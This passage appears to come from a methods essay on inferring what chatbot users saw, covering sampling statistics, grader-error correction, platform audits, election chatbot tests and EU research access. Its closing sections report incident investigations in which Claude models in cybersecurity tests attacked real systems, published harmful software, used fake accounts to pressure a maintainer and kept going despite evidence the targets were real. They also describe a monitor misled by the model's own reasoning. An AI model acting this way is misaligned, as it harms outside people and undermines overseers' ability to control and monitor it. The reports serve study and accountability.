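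Misbehaviour rates also varied while a single model was in use. In the typical category, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, although edits to the system prompt may explain part of it. So an investigator who has identified the right model should still match the date as closely as she can.

### Unknown wording and missing conversation

The user probably remembers what she wanted to know better than the words she typed. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how much the wording of medical questions affects the answers. They gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked matched pairs of questions about the treatments, such as "Is X safe for Y?" and "Is X dangerous for Y?" Another model judged whether the two answers reached the same conclusion.

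Yun and colleagues found that answers to oppositely worded questions agreed for 72.0% of pairs. When they asked the same positive question twice, the answers agreed 76.2% of the time. Most of the disagreement therefore came from random sampling, and the opposite wording added about four percentage points. In conversations of several turns, where the simulated patient kept pressing the same view, agreement fell from 78.4% to 70.7%. The models always received the same evidence. A chatbot that searches the web might vary more, since a differently worded question can return different pages.

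Other results suggest that ordinary rewording often has little effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) paraphrased 262 questions about which of two problems to deal with first, keeping every fact and option, and found no reliable change in four models' choices. Answers to a single question can still change a lot when the average does not. In one example from *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), a small model answered a medical question correctly with three styles of instruction and incorrectly with two others.

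The investigator can ask the user to write the question several times from memory, test each version, and weight the results by how likely each wording seems:

| Wording | How likely she typed it | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it safe to take A with B?" | 50% | 1% |
| "I'm on A. Can I take B?" | 30% | 2% |
| "My friend takes both, so that's fine, right?" | 20% | 8% |

The weighted average is 0.5 × 1% + 0.3 × 2% + 0.2 × 8% = 2.7%. If she has no good reason for the weights, it is better to report the whole range from 1% to 8%. She should choose the wordings before seeing any answers. Otherwise the user's lawyer could try new wordings until a bad answer appeared, and the company's lawyer could keep only the wordings that produced warnings.

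Earlier messages are harder to replace. The ChatGPT conversations in *Bowling with ChatGPT* averaged 6.0 turns, compared with 1.7 in WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot conversations, so a question tested alone in a new chat may be quite unlike what real users send. If the user thinks she had already been discussing her medicines for a while, the investigator can reuse the formula for version changes, with *w* as the probability that an earlier message affected the answer. If the isolated question gives a rate of 2%, *w* is 30%, and nothing is known about the missing messages, the rate could be anywhere from 1.4% to 31.4%.

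### Repeated answers and automated graders

Three hundred answers contain less information than they seem to if many of them come from the same wording. Suppose the investigator used ten wordings, 30 times each. Answers to one wording tend to resemble each other, and statisticians measure this with a correlation *c*. If each wording has *m* answers, the effective number of answers is

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*c*]

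With *c* = 0.1, this is 300 / 3.9, or about 77. The interval around 2% widens from 0.9–4.3% to about 0.5–8%, and the upper limit on the rate when no bad answers are seen rises from 1% to nearly 4%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for analysing model tests, cites work in which allowing for such clusters more than tripled the standard errors. Bowyer and colleagues add that the standard correction is unreliable with small samples, so ten wordings are barely enough to use it.

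The investigator should also check which wordings produced the bad answers. If one wording produced all six, its rate is 6/30, or 20%, and the other nine may have rates close to zero. The 2% average would then describe none of them, and the important question would be whether this user typed the wording that produced the bad answers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) treat each query as having its own probability of producing a bad output, and note that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

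Answers collected from one account in one afternoon may also come from a single test group in a staged rollout, so she should spread the questions over several days and accounts.

If she uses another model to sort the answers, its mistakes can matter more than random variation. Let *s* be the share of bad answers that the grader catches, and *g* the share of good answers that it correctly passes. The share it flags is

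*f* = *sp* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *p*)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025):

*p* = (*f* + *g* − 1) / (*s* + *g* − 1)

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT‑5.4 judged whether pairs of reviewers' comments on scientific papers were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so *s* = 0.871 and *g* = 0.968. If a grader with the same accuracy flagged six of the 300 medicine answers (2%), the corrected rate would be −1.4%, which is impossible. Such a grader would wrongly flag about ten answers even if all 300 were good, so the six it flagged could easily all be mistakes.

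People should therefore read every flagged answer when bad answers are rare. They also need to read a random sample of the rest, because a grader can miss most of the bad ones. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a grader that reported no problems in conversations with a customer-service system, although it had caught only about a fifth of the kinds of problem that people found. The paper points out that a reported rate of 0% puts no upper limit on the true rate unless someone has measured how much the grader misses. If the investigator knew that her grader caught 20% of bad answers, zero flags in 300 answers would still be consistent with a true rate of about 5%. Correction is almost useless with a very weak grader, because *s* + *g* − 1 is then close to zero and a small error in any of the figures changes the result greatly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026)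 discusses this problem.

### Complaints from a large number of users

A complaint reaches an investigator because something seemed to go wrong, so it is not a random sample of answers. Suppose bad answers are very rare, at one in 10,000. With 20,000 users, the chance that at least one person reads a bad answer is

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

A complaint can therefore be true even if the chatbot almost always gives the right warning. It shows that the answer was possible, but it is weak evidence of how often other people saw it.

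Individual complaints are also harder to believe when errors are rare. If one answer in 10,000 is bad, about two users read a bad answer and one of them reports it. If 0.1% of the other users mistakenly report a bad answer, they add about 20 false reports. A sincere report then has about a 5% chance of being true (one in 21), compared with 91% when 2% of answers were bad.

The number of complaints can't replace testing. In the earlier example, 20,000 users made 220 reports, a rate of 1.1%, although 2% of users had read a bad answer. News coverage could increase both true and false reports, and people who became ill are more likely to complain than people who ignored the advice. Drug regulators have the same problem with reports of side effects. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance advises against using voluntary reports to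 calculate how often a side effect occurs.

The investigator must also avoid counting a complaint twice. If she raises her estimate of *p* because this user complained and then uses the same complaint as testimony in Bayes' rule, she will be too confident. Other users' complaints can help her estimate *p*, but only if they are independent and she has some idea how many people would report such an answer by mistake.

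### How to word the conclusion

A useful conclusion gives the test results and the probability that the user would give her account if she had read the answer and if she had not. It keeps the results separate from assumptions about her memory, so that a reader who disagrees with an assumption can change it. No number of good answers justifies concluding that the chatbot does not give the answer she described. Saying only that the tests are consistent with her account is too weak, because almost any result would be consistent with it.

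With the invented figures, and with people checking all the answers, the investigator could write:

From 8 to 12 June 2026, the investigator put ten wordings of the question to the chatbot, 30 times each, in new chats with memory off. Six of the 300 answers called the medicines safe together without a warning. The estimated rate is therefore 2%, with a 95% interval of 0.5% to 8% that allows for the repeated wordings. An older version probably answered the user on 3 March, and the investigator could not test it, so how often it gave such answers is unknown. If half of the users who read such an answer would report it, and between 0.1% and 1% of other users would report one by mistake, the user's account is 50 to 500 times as likely if she read such an answer as if she did not. Nobody has measured these reporting rates. If the March version also gave such answers 2% of the time, the probability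 that she read one is between about 50% and 91%. It would be lower if people often forget a warning that came with a reassurance. The exact words of the answer remain unknown, and a saved copy of the chat or tests of the March version could change this conclusion.

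## What audits of online platforms show about inferring what people saw

Long before chatbots became common, researchers were trying to work out what users of search engines and social networks had seen, because these platforms also show different things to different people and change without notice. Researchers usually do this through audits, collecting what a platform displays under known conditions and comparing the results. Some audits record what real people saw, while others, like the investigator's 300 questions in June, show only what the system can produce.

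### The main designs

In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig and colleagues (2014) described several designs for auditing online platforms, borrowing the idea from studies of housing discrimination in which two people who differ only in race ask a landlord about the same flat. On a website, researchers can replace the two people with software that operates accounts, or recruit real users as testers. Researchers now also ask users to donate their histories, and a few have worked with the companies' own data.

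| Design | What researchers collect | What it can show about exposure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted accounts | what the platform displays to accounts run by software | what a user who behaved like the script could have seen | no real person saw it |
| Browser capture | pages as they appeared to volunteers | what those volunteers saw | volunteers may be unusual, and phone apps are hard to cover |
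| Data donation | histories that users download and hand over | what the company recorded for those users | deleted and unsaved material is missing |
| Platform-supplied data | the company's logs, or content from a public API | what all users saw, if the logs are complete | the company usually decides what to release |

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) notes that scripted accounts give researchers the most control but behave less naturally than people. Histories donated by users reflect real behaviour but don't allow controlled comparisons. Public API data describe the content on a platform but not how its algorithm selects from it.

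Surveys of AI use can help estimate roughly how many people could have read a wrong answer, but they don't show what any of them read. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) cites a March 2026 poll in which 39% of Americans said they had used AI to understand politics at least rarely.

### Separating personalisation from noise on Google Search

Two people may get different results for the same Google search because of something Google knows about them, or because Google updated its index between the searches, sent them to different data centres, or put one of them in a trial of a new feature. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) developed a way to separate personalisation from the other causes in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, an extended version of a 2013 paper.

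They recruited 200 people with Google accounts and 100 with Bing accounts, paid them $2 each, and had their browsers run 80 searches through a server that recorded the results. Each time a participant's browser made a search, the server had two new accounts make the same search at the same moment. The two new accounts were identical, so any difference between their results had to be noise. If *D* is the share of results that differ, then

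personalisation = *D*(user, control) − *D*(control, duplicate)

Hannák and colleagues attributed differences in an average of 11.7% of Google results and 15.8% of Bing results to personalisation, and described these figures as lower bounds. On Google, results varied most for searches about companies and politics, and least for factual and health searches such as "what is gout".

To find the causes, the researchers created accounts that differed in one feature, such as age or browsing history, and ran 120 searches from each account every day for 30 days. Only the user's location and login status had a measurable effect. These results date from 2012 and 2013, and today's search engines may behave differently.

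An earlier search could also affect a later one. When the researchers searched from Boston for the clothing shop Urban Outfitters just after searching for "hawaii", Google included the company's shops in Hawaii. This effect disappeared after ten minutes, so they waited 11 minutes between searches.

### What carries over to chatbots

Several of these precautions work for chatbots too. The investigator can send the same question from different accounts at the same time and from the same location, using the ordinary chat page instead of the API. Hannák and colleagues avoided search APIs because earlier research had found that they sometimes returned different results from the website. Kirgis and colleagues later found a similar difference for GPT‑4o. But waiting 11 minutes between questions would not be enough, because a chatbot's memory can carry information over for months, so she would need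 to use new accounts or turn memory off.

The subtraction doesn't work as well. Two identical Google accounts got nearly the same results, while two identical chatbot accounts rarely get the same text. Sorting the answers into categories removes the differences in wording, but another problem remains. Suppose the chatbot warns 70% of users about the two medicines, and 95% of users whose memory mentions a kidney condition. Then

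*D*(control, duplicate) = 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42

*D*(user, control) = 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.32

The formula gives −10 percentage points, although the memory has a large effect. The user's answers are more consistent than the controls', so they disagree with the controls less often than the controls disagree with each other. The investigator can correct this by also asking twice from the user's account, where the answers would differ 9.5% of the time, and subtracting the average of the two noise levels:

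0.32 − (0.42 + 0.095) / 2 ≈ 0.06

This equals the square of the difference between the two warning rates, (0.95 − 0.70)². In practice, it is simpler to ask many times from both kinds of account and compare the warning rates directly.

A control account also removes only the effects of the day it runs. In June the investigator can measure how much memory affects a June answer, but can no longer run a control account on 3 March.

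### Repeating TikTok audits three years later

Audits go out of date. Mosnar and colleagues tested how quickly by repeating two studies of TikTok's For You page, which recommends short videos. Boeker and Urman (2022) and Vombatkere and colleagues (2024) had both used scripted accounts to find out how location, watching, liking and following affect the recommendations. Mosnar and colleagues also used a measure of video similarity from Mousavi and colleagues (2024).

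The work took five months and about nine person-months of labour. One study's published code lacked essential parts, such as its database structure, and the link to the other study's code no longer worked. TikTok had changed its web page, so the researchers had to rewrite the software that read it, and the page changed several more times while they were using the software. They also had to handle livestreams and advertisements, which made up about a quarter of the items. One of the original scripts followed a sports event that was long over, so they chose new topics.

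In January and February 2025 they ran pairs of accounts that differed in one respect. Each account watched 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart. Some of the results differed greatly from the earlier ones:

| Measure | Earlier studies | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the feeds of two accounts that behaved identically | 35% | 10% |
| Action with the strongest effect on recommendations | following a creator | watching a video for longer |
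| Effect of watching more than 75% of a video | little further effect | strong effect when the account watched it four times |
| Share of recommended videos that matched the account's interests | 30–50% | about 36% for topics, 6% for chosen creators |

TikTok may have changed its algorithm, but there are other possible explanations. Mosnar and colleagues found that some earlier scripts had watched a smaller fraction of each video they were supposed to like than of other videos, which could have hidden the effect of watching. They also requested their own accounts' records under European data protection law. The lists of watched videos were almost complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing. The same was true of ordinary accounts that used the website instead of the phone app. TikTok may therefore have ignored these likes and follows, which would make following seem to have little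 effect no matter how much weight the algorithm normally gives it.

This check would also be useful for chatbots. An investigator who questions a chatbot with a script can then download the test account's history and see whether it matches what she thinks she sent and received.

The choice of measure also affected the results. By a strict measure of how many hashtags two videos shared, feeds in the United States were 25–38% similar to each other, and most comparisons involving feeds in other countries gave about a tenth of that. When one matching hashtag was enough, the figures were 80–90% within the United States and about 65% for most comparisons involving other countries. Both calculations used the same videos, so reporting only one measure could have made location look either decisive or fairly unimportant.

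Auditors often don't publish the items their accounts received. Mosnar and colleagues point out that without these items, nobody can tell whether the algorithm changed or only the videos on the platform did. For the same reason, someone who tests a chatbot today should save the full answers, even if she needs only a score. A later investigator may want to sort them into different categories.

### The Facebook and Instagram election experiments

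With company logs, researchers can study real users instead of imitating them. Before the 2020 US election, Meta agreed to let outside academics design experiments on Facebook and Instagram with users who had consented. In one experiment, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, from late September to late December. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content, and more content from untrustworthy sources, than users with the standard feed. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. In other experiments in the project, removing reshared posts or reducing content from like-minded sources also had no measurable effect on polarisation.

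In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi and colleagues criticised the chronological-feed study. Meta had made temporary emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election to limit false claims about voter fraud, and these overlapped with the experiment. According to the paper, the changes reduced misinformation in the standard feed. Readers of the study could therefore have wrongly concluded that Facebook's usual algorithm protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed.

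Guess and colleagues replied that their original paper had already cautioned that another version of the algorithm might have produced different results. That is a reasonable defence of the experiment, which assigned people to feeds at random and studied both groups during the same months. But the critics are right that it can't show how a chronological feed would have compared with Facebook's algorithm in an ordinary year, because it tested only the version in use that autumn.

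A chatbot company's logs could mislead in the same way. Suppose the company tightened its medical filter on 10 March and later reported that only 0.5% of answers that month were wrong. That figure could be accurate for the month but far too low for answers given on 3 March. A user who asked that day would need daily figures and the date of the change.

Companies' explanations of their own systems can also be wrong. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites research on TikTok accounts that had never commented on anything. TikTok explained 34% of the videos it recommended to these accounts by saying they had commented on similar videos.

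### Chatbots and elections

Researchers have tested chatbots on elections more systematically than on almost any other subject, and the disputes about these tests resemble the earlier disputes. In early 2024 experts rated 130 answers from five models to questions that voters might ask. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that about half were inaccurate, but describes the sample as small and not necessarily representative. The AI Democracy Projects (2024), which organised the test, warned that many small errors could together frustrate people into giving up on voting. This is plausible, but the test had no data on what voters had read.

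The test could not show what people saw in Meta's own app. A Meta spokesman called the findings "meaningless" because the test did not exactly match the experience people typically have with a chatbot, Fortune (2024) reported. The objection was fair, but "meaningless" was too dismissive, because other companies build products on Meta's models and their customers read the answers too.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues collected a much larger record for *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025). They wrote 573 questions and combined each with 22 variations, such as "I am a Democrat" or a request to explain the reasoning, which gave 12,606 prompts. They sent these to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024.

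The answers to some questions should not have depended on the news, so a change in those answers probably meant that the system had changed. Cen and colleagues found both gradual drift and sudden shifts. Some shifts matched updates the companies had announced, while others had no known explanation. The changes were often mild but persisted across many questions.

The researchers published all the answers and explain that they covered as many topics as they could because nobody can capture a model's behaviour afterwards. If a voter now says that a model told her something false in October 2024, an investigator can look up how that model answered similar questions that week, which is far more informative than testing a 2026 model. However, the study sent its prompts directly to the models and used outside tools to give some of them web search, so the record may not match what people saw in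 the chat apps.

Continuous records are especially useful for detecting brief changes. Metaxa and Engler describe AI Watchman, a project that asks models the same questions on hundreds of topics every week. In September 2025, while Texas was debating a bill on abortion medication, its measurements indicated that GPT‑5 was refusing more questions about abortion. The rate returned to normal a week later. Metaxa and Engler do not claim that the debate caused the change. Someone who tested GPT‑5 in October would have found nothing unusual, and might have doubted a user who remembered a refusal.

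Metaxa and Engler recommend asking each question 15 to 25 times. That should be enough to find a model's usual answer, but if an error appears in 2% of answers, 20 attempts would miss it about two times out of three. Repetition is also expensive. Asking five models 300 questions 20 times each would take 30,000 requests, or about 1.6 million a year if the test ran weekly.

### The test of seven chatbots in autumn 2026

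The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good ran a test of this kind before the 2026 midterm elections. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on 151,872 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The questions covered 63 close races and copied popular Google autocomplete suggestions word for word.

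In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. About 33% of Claude's answers to these questions were outdated or wrong, compared with 25% of Copilot's and 10% of ChatGPT's. The chatbots refused, returned an error message or gave no answer for 32% of the voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

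NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reported Anthropic's objection that part of the test had used the company's developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web version.

Anthropic's objection is a serious one, since GPT‑4o behaved very differently in the app and the API in 2025. But GPT‑5 showed no clear difference in the same experiment, so the choice of interface doesn't automatically invalidate a test. The nonprofit's reply is the right kind of evidence, and how much it settles depends on how many web answers it collected and when. To have an 80% chance of telling an error rate of 33% from one of 15%, the testers would need about

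(0.33 × 0.67 + 0.15 × 0.85) × (2.8 / 0.18)² ≈ 85

answers from each interface. Ideally they would send the same questions to both at the same time, as Hannák and colleagues did with their control accounts.

The 13.9% figure depends on how many questions the testers put to each chatbot, so it would not be the share of voters who read something wrong even if the two interfaces gave identical answers. For the three chatbots with separate figures, the average error rate is about 23% if each counts equally, but it would be about 12% if 90% of voters used ChatGPT and 5% used each of the others. People may also word questions differently when they talk to a chatbot than when they type into a search box.

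Other tests from the same year gave very different error rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that the research company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections from four chatbots. In Gardner's report, 5.1% of answers across all questions contained a clear factual error. The two tests used different questions and chatbots, and probably different definitions of an error, so neither figure is a good estimate of the chance that the answer to a particular voter's question contained an error.

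It is better to look for saved answers to that question. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, collected 2,400 answers about voting from six models for ten US states, an average of 40 per model in each state, spread over various questions. A voter in Ohio who remembers being told a wrong deadline might find a few relevant answers, but a voter outside those ten states would find none.

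### Volunteer panels and donated histories

Unlike scripted tests, volunteers can supply answers that real people needed and read, shaped by the user's wording, saved memory and earlier messages. A browser extension that saves the page can also capture answers after any filter has changed them, including those in chats that the user never saves to an account.

The main difficulty is size. Suppose 20,000 of a chatbot's 100 million users ask about the two medicines. A random panel of 1,000 users would contain an average of

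1,000 × 20,000 / 100,000,000 = 0.2

people who asked, and if 2% of answers are wrong, the researchers would need about 250 such panels to expect one wrong answer. Panels are therefore much better at measuring common experiences, such as how often a chatbot cites a news site, than at finding evidence for one person's complaint.

Volunteers also differ from other users. The participants in Hannák and colleagues' study came from 43 US states but were younger than average. Internet Explorer users had trouble with the recording set-up, so the panel probably contained too few of them. The researchers could find only 100 people with Bing accounts. A chatbot study that relied on a browser extension would miss people who use only the phone app.

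Donations after a scandal can be biased in the other direction. If 2% of users read a wrong answer and they are three times as likely as others to donate their histories, the share of wrong answers in the donations would be

(0.02 × 3) / (0.02 × 3 + 0.98) ≈ 5.8%

A panel recruited before anyone knew about the problem would avoid this bias, but someone has to pay for it without knowing what it will be needed for. The costs include recruiting and paying participants, storing private conversations securely, and keeping the software working when the website changes.

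Auditors also face legal risk. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers used a browser extension to collect political advertisements, citing users' privacy. Metaxa and Engler expect that some AI companies may take legal action against independent testing, and they want legislators to protect researchers who do it.

### Access under the EU's Digital Services Act

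The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers some rights they don't have in most other places. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These rules cover a chatbot, whatever its size, only if the Commission has designated it or it is part of a designated service, as Grok is part of X.

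Article 37 of the Act requires designated services to pay for an independent audit every year. Solarova and colleagues found that the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok used inconsistent methods that often lacked technical depth. The auditors followed a standard that grew out of financial auditing, which checks whether a company's controls exist and work at the time of the examination. This suits accounts, which don't change by themselves, but it reveals little about what an algorithm showed people on other days. Solarova and colleagues propose adding tests that simulate users.

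Article 40(12) lets researchers access publicly available data on a designated service if they study systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public health. Mosnar and colleagues relied on this provision when they ran scripted accounts on TikTok, which may have broken the company's terms of use. The provision is a weaker basis for studying private chats than for studying Grok's public replies to posts on X.

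Article 40(4) also lets researchers request data that isn't public, such as logs of what users saw. A national regulator must first approve the researchers and their project. The detailed rules have applied since October 2025. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, so the medicine user could not use Article 40(4) to get her own answer. She could, however, request her personal data under the GDPR.

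If the company does not have the requested data, it can also ask the regulator to change the request. Even if the Act covered ChatGPT, a researcher who asked in June for temporary chats from 3 March would probably be two months too late.

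## Incident investigations that re-ran the model

Outside auditors of a platform rarely have both a record of the disputed conversation and the system that took part in it. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had both in 2026, when each investigated cybersecurity tests in which AI models had gone beyond their task and acted against real people or organisations. The transcripts already showed what the models had done. The investigators re-ran the models to learn how likely that behaviour had been and what had caused it.

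### Finding the transcripts

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had reached real computer systems during capture-the-flag exercises. In these exercises, a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's fuller assessment, published in September, covers four incidents. In each case the model's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

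Anthropic found the first three incidents with an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. The search wrongly left out some transcripts, which Anthropic noticed in August while collecting material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

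Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

Automated reviewers like this can be misled by the reasoning of the model they review, an effect Anthropic measured with one of its monitors. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions in the most serious incident when it could read the model's reasoning, in which the model repeatedly described the targets as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The wider search did find this incident, so its reviewer was not completely misled. But a company that used a model to search its logs for dangerous medical advice might miss answers in which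 the original model confidently explained why the advice was safe.

### Restarting a model from a recorded point

Resampling means restarting a model many times from one point in a transcript. If *h* is everything up to that point, and a behaviour appears in *k* of *K* re-runs, then

P(behaviour | *h*) ≈ *k* / *K*

The transcript contains one continuation, and the re-runs show how typical it was.

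One of the four incidents involved a research model that Anthropic used internally. The model's practice target shut down partway through the exercise, so the model searched for it on the real internet. It decided that the internet was a replica and broke into an unrelated system. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped. Someone who read only the transcript could reasonably conclude that the model stopped once it understood what it was doing.

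Anthropic restarted the model from that point and let it take up to ten more actions. It backed off in only 5.5% of the re-runs, so the original decision may have been luck. Anthropic then changed what the model had in front of it:

| Change before the re-run | Re-runs in which the model backed off |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Fake company name or other clearly fake details | 0% |
| Reasoning begins by asserting that the internet is simulated | 0% |
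| Reasoning begins with neutral words | 14% |
| Reasoning begins by asserting that the situation is real | 100% |

The evidence about the company mattered, since the model never backed off without it. The neutral words are a useful check on the method because they favoured neither conclusion. The model still backed off more than twice as often with them, so inserting any text may change the result.

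A rate of 5.5% does not mean that the model would have continued indefinitely. If each further stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the chance that it ended within ten stretches would be

1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 43%

If the model's decisions were strongly correlated, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

Resampling could be just as informative about an ordinary chat. Suppose the transcript of the medicine conversation contains a clear warning, but when the company re-runs the reply 200 times, only 11 of the new replies include one. The transcript still shows that this user received the warning, but the company would be wrong to present her conversation as evidence of what other users read.

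The choice of starting point can change the answer a great deal. Suppose the chatbot confuses one medicine with another early in 10% of conversations, and 60% of those end with a false reassurance, compared with 1% of the rest. The overall rate is

0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 6.9%

An investigator who restarts the model just after the confusion will get a rate of about 60%. That rate is accurate for users whose conversations had already gone wrong, but far too high for users in general. Anthropic similarly acknowledges that some of the misbehaviour in its own re-runs may have only continued what was already in the transcript.

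Anthropic also restarted other models from the same points. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, held back on the next turn in about 23% of its re-runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 held back in all of its re-runs. An investigator with the full transcript but only Opus 5 might have doubted that any Claude model had gone ahead. In the research model's transcript, however, Opus 5 almost never held back at the point where the attack began. A newer model is therefore an unreliable substitute even when the exact input is known.

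### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

Based on the reasoning the models had written, Anthropic said in July that the incidents were closer to operational failures, and that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggested that the models may have interpreted the evidence in a way that let them keep believing in the simulation, and left open whether they had knowingly disregarded signs that the targets were real. In September, Anthropic withdrew the July claim and wrote that it should not have relied solely on what Claude said it believed.

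The change came mainly from the Mythos 5 incident, in which the model published harmful software in a public library that programmers use. Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident, without the surrounding transcript, to a separate copy of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly treated only 1% as signs of the real internet. The model could evidently recognise the evidence, but rarely did so during the task.

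Anthropic then tested whether the stated belief explained the behaviour. It re-ran the model with stronger evidence that the internet was real, introduced at the point where the model was about to commit to its plan. The share of re-runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. If the model had acted mainly because it thought nothing was real, it should have acted outside the test environment less often.

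The belief had some effect. When Anthropic added a line stating unambiguously that the system was live on the public internet, the model never continued with its original approach, though in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The same method gave a different explanation for Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. The model acted against the company in about 69% of unedited re-runs. Adding a record showing that the business was real and years old made almost no difference (67%). Adding a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read information. An explicit prohibition from the operator lowered it to zero. The model's assumption that it had permission therefore seems to have mattered much more than whether it thought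 the company was real.

Questioning the models gave less consistent results. Opus 4.7 answered that it was authorised in 75% of samples, but when Anthropic asked who had authorised it, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the question appeared as a private note that the operators would not read. Anthropic also looked for signs of doubt in the models' internal activity. It found some for Mythos 5, but considered them too weak to be conclusive.

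The re-runs have limits too. Another Claude model invented the tool results after the restart, because reconnecting the models to real targets would have been dangerous. Automated graders classified most of the output, and Anthropic could not check all of it by hand. It has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in single rates, and the earlier formula for grader errors shows why. If *s* and *g* are again the shares of bad and good outputs that the grader classifies correctly, the difference between the flagged rates in two conditions is

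*f*₁ − *f*₂ = (*s* + *g* − 1)(*p*₁ − *p*₂)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true rates. With *s* = 0.9 and *g* = 0.95, the measured difference is 85% of the true one, and the false alarms cancel out. This is valid only if the grader is equally accurate in both conditions. An inserted claim that everything is simulated could influence the grader as well as the model.

A complete transcript doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes either. On 10 September Anthropic corrected two details in its assessment. The harmful software had been available for less than an hour, not about 90 minutes, and the research model had got into one neighbouring system, not several.

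### The AISI incident and its replay

AISI discovered its own incident on 28 July 2026, when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of affected Mythos 5 runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
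|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the change. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

The rate for Mythos 5 is 21%, with a Wilson interval of 11% to 35%. That interval assumes independent runs, but one agent had left public messages that later agents found and used. The task instructions were also wrong in some runs, so the true uncertainty is larger. The rate applies only to these test conditions, in which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

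In August UK AISI wrote that it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. This was a better position than Anthropic's in July, given how little either had tested by then. AISI also searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

The follow-up appeared on 23 October. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduces the work, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. Long tasks produce more text than a model can process at once, so software periodically replaces the earlier transcript with a summary. The researchers made such a summary of the transcript up to just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 clarifications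 that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while a simulator supplied the tool results. In separate runs, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued in all 25 re-runs. The reasoning behind the rule of three, applied to the zero re-runs in which it did not continue, puts the true rate of continuing at about 89% or more. Adding an explicit section telling the model not to attack reduced the count to 3 of 25, with an interval of about 4% to 30%. "Continuing" included preparing an attack, so these figures are not rates of completed attacks.

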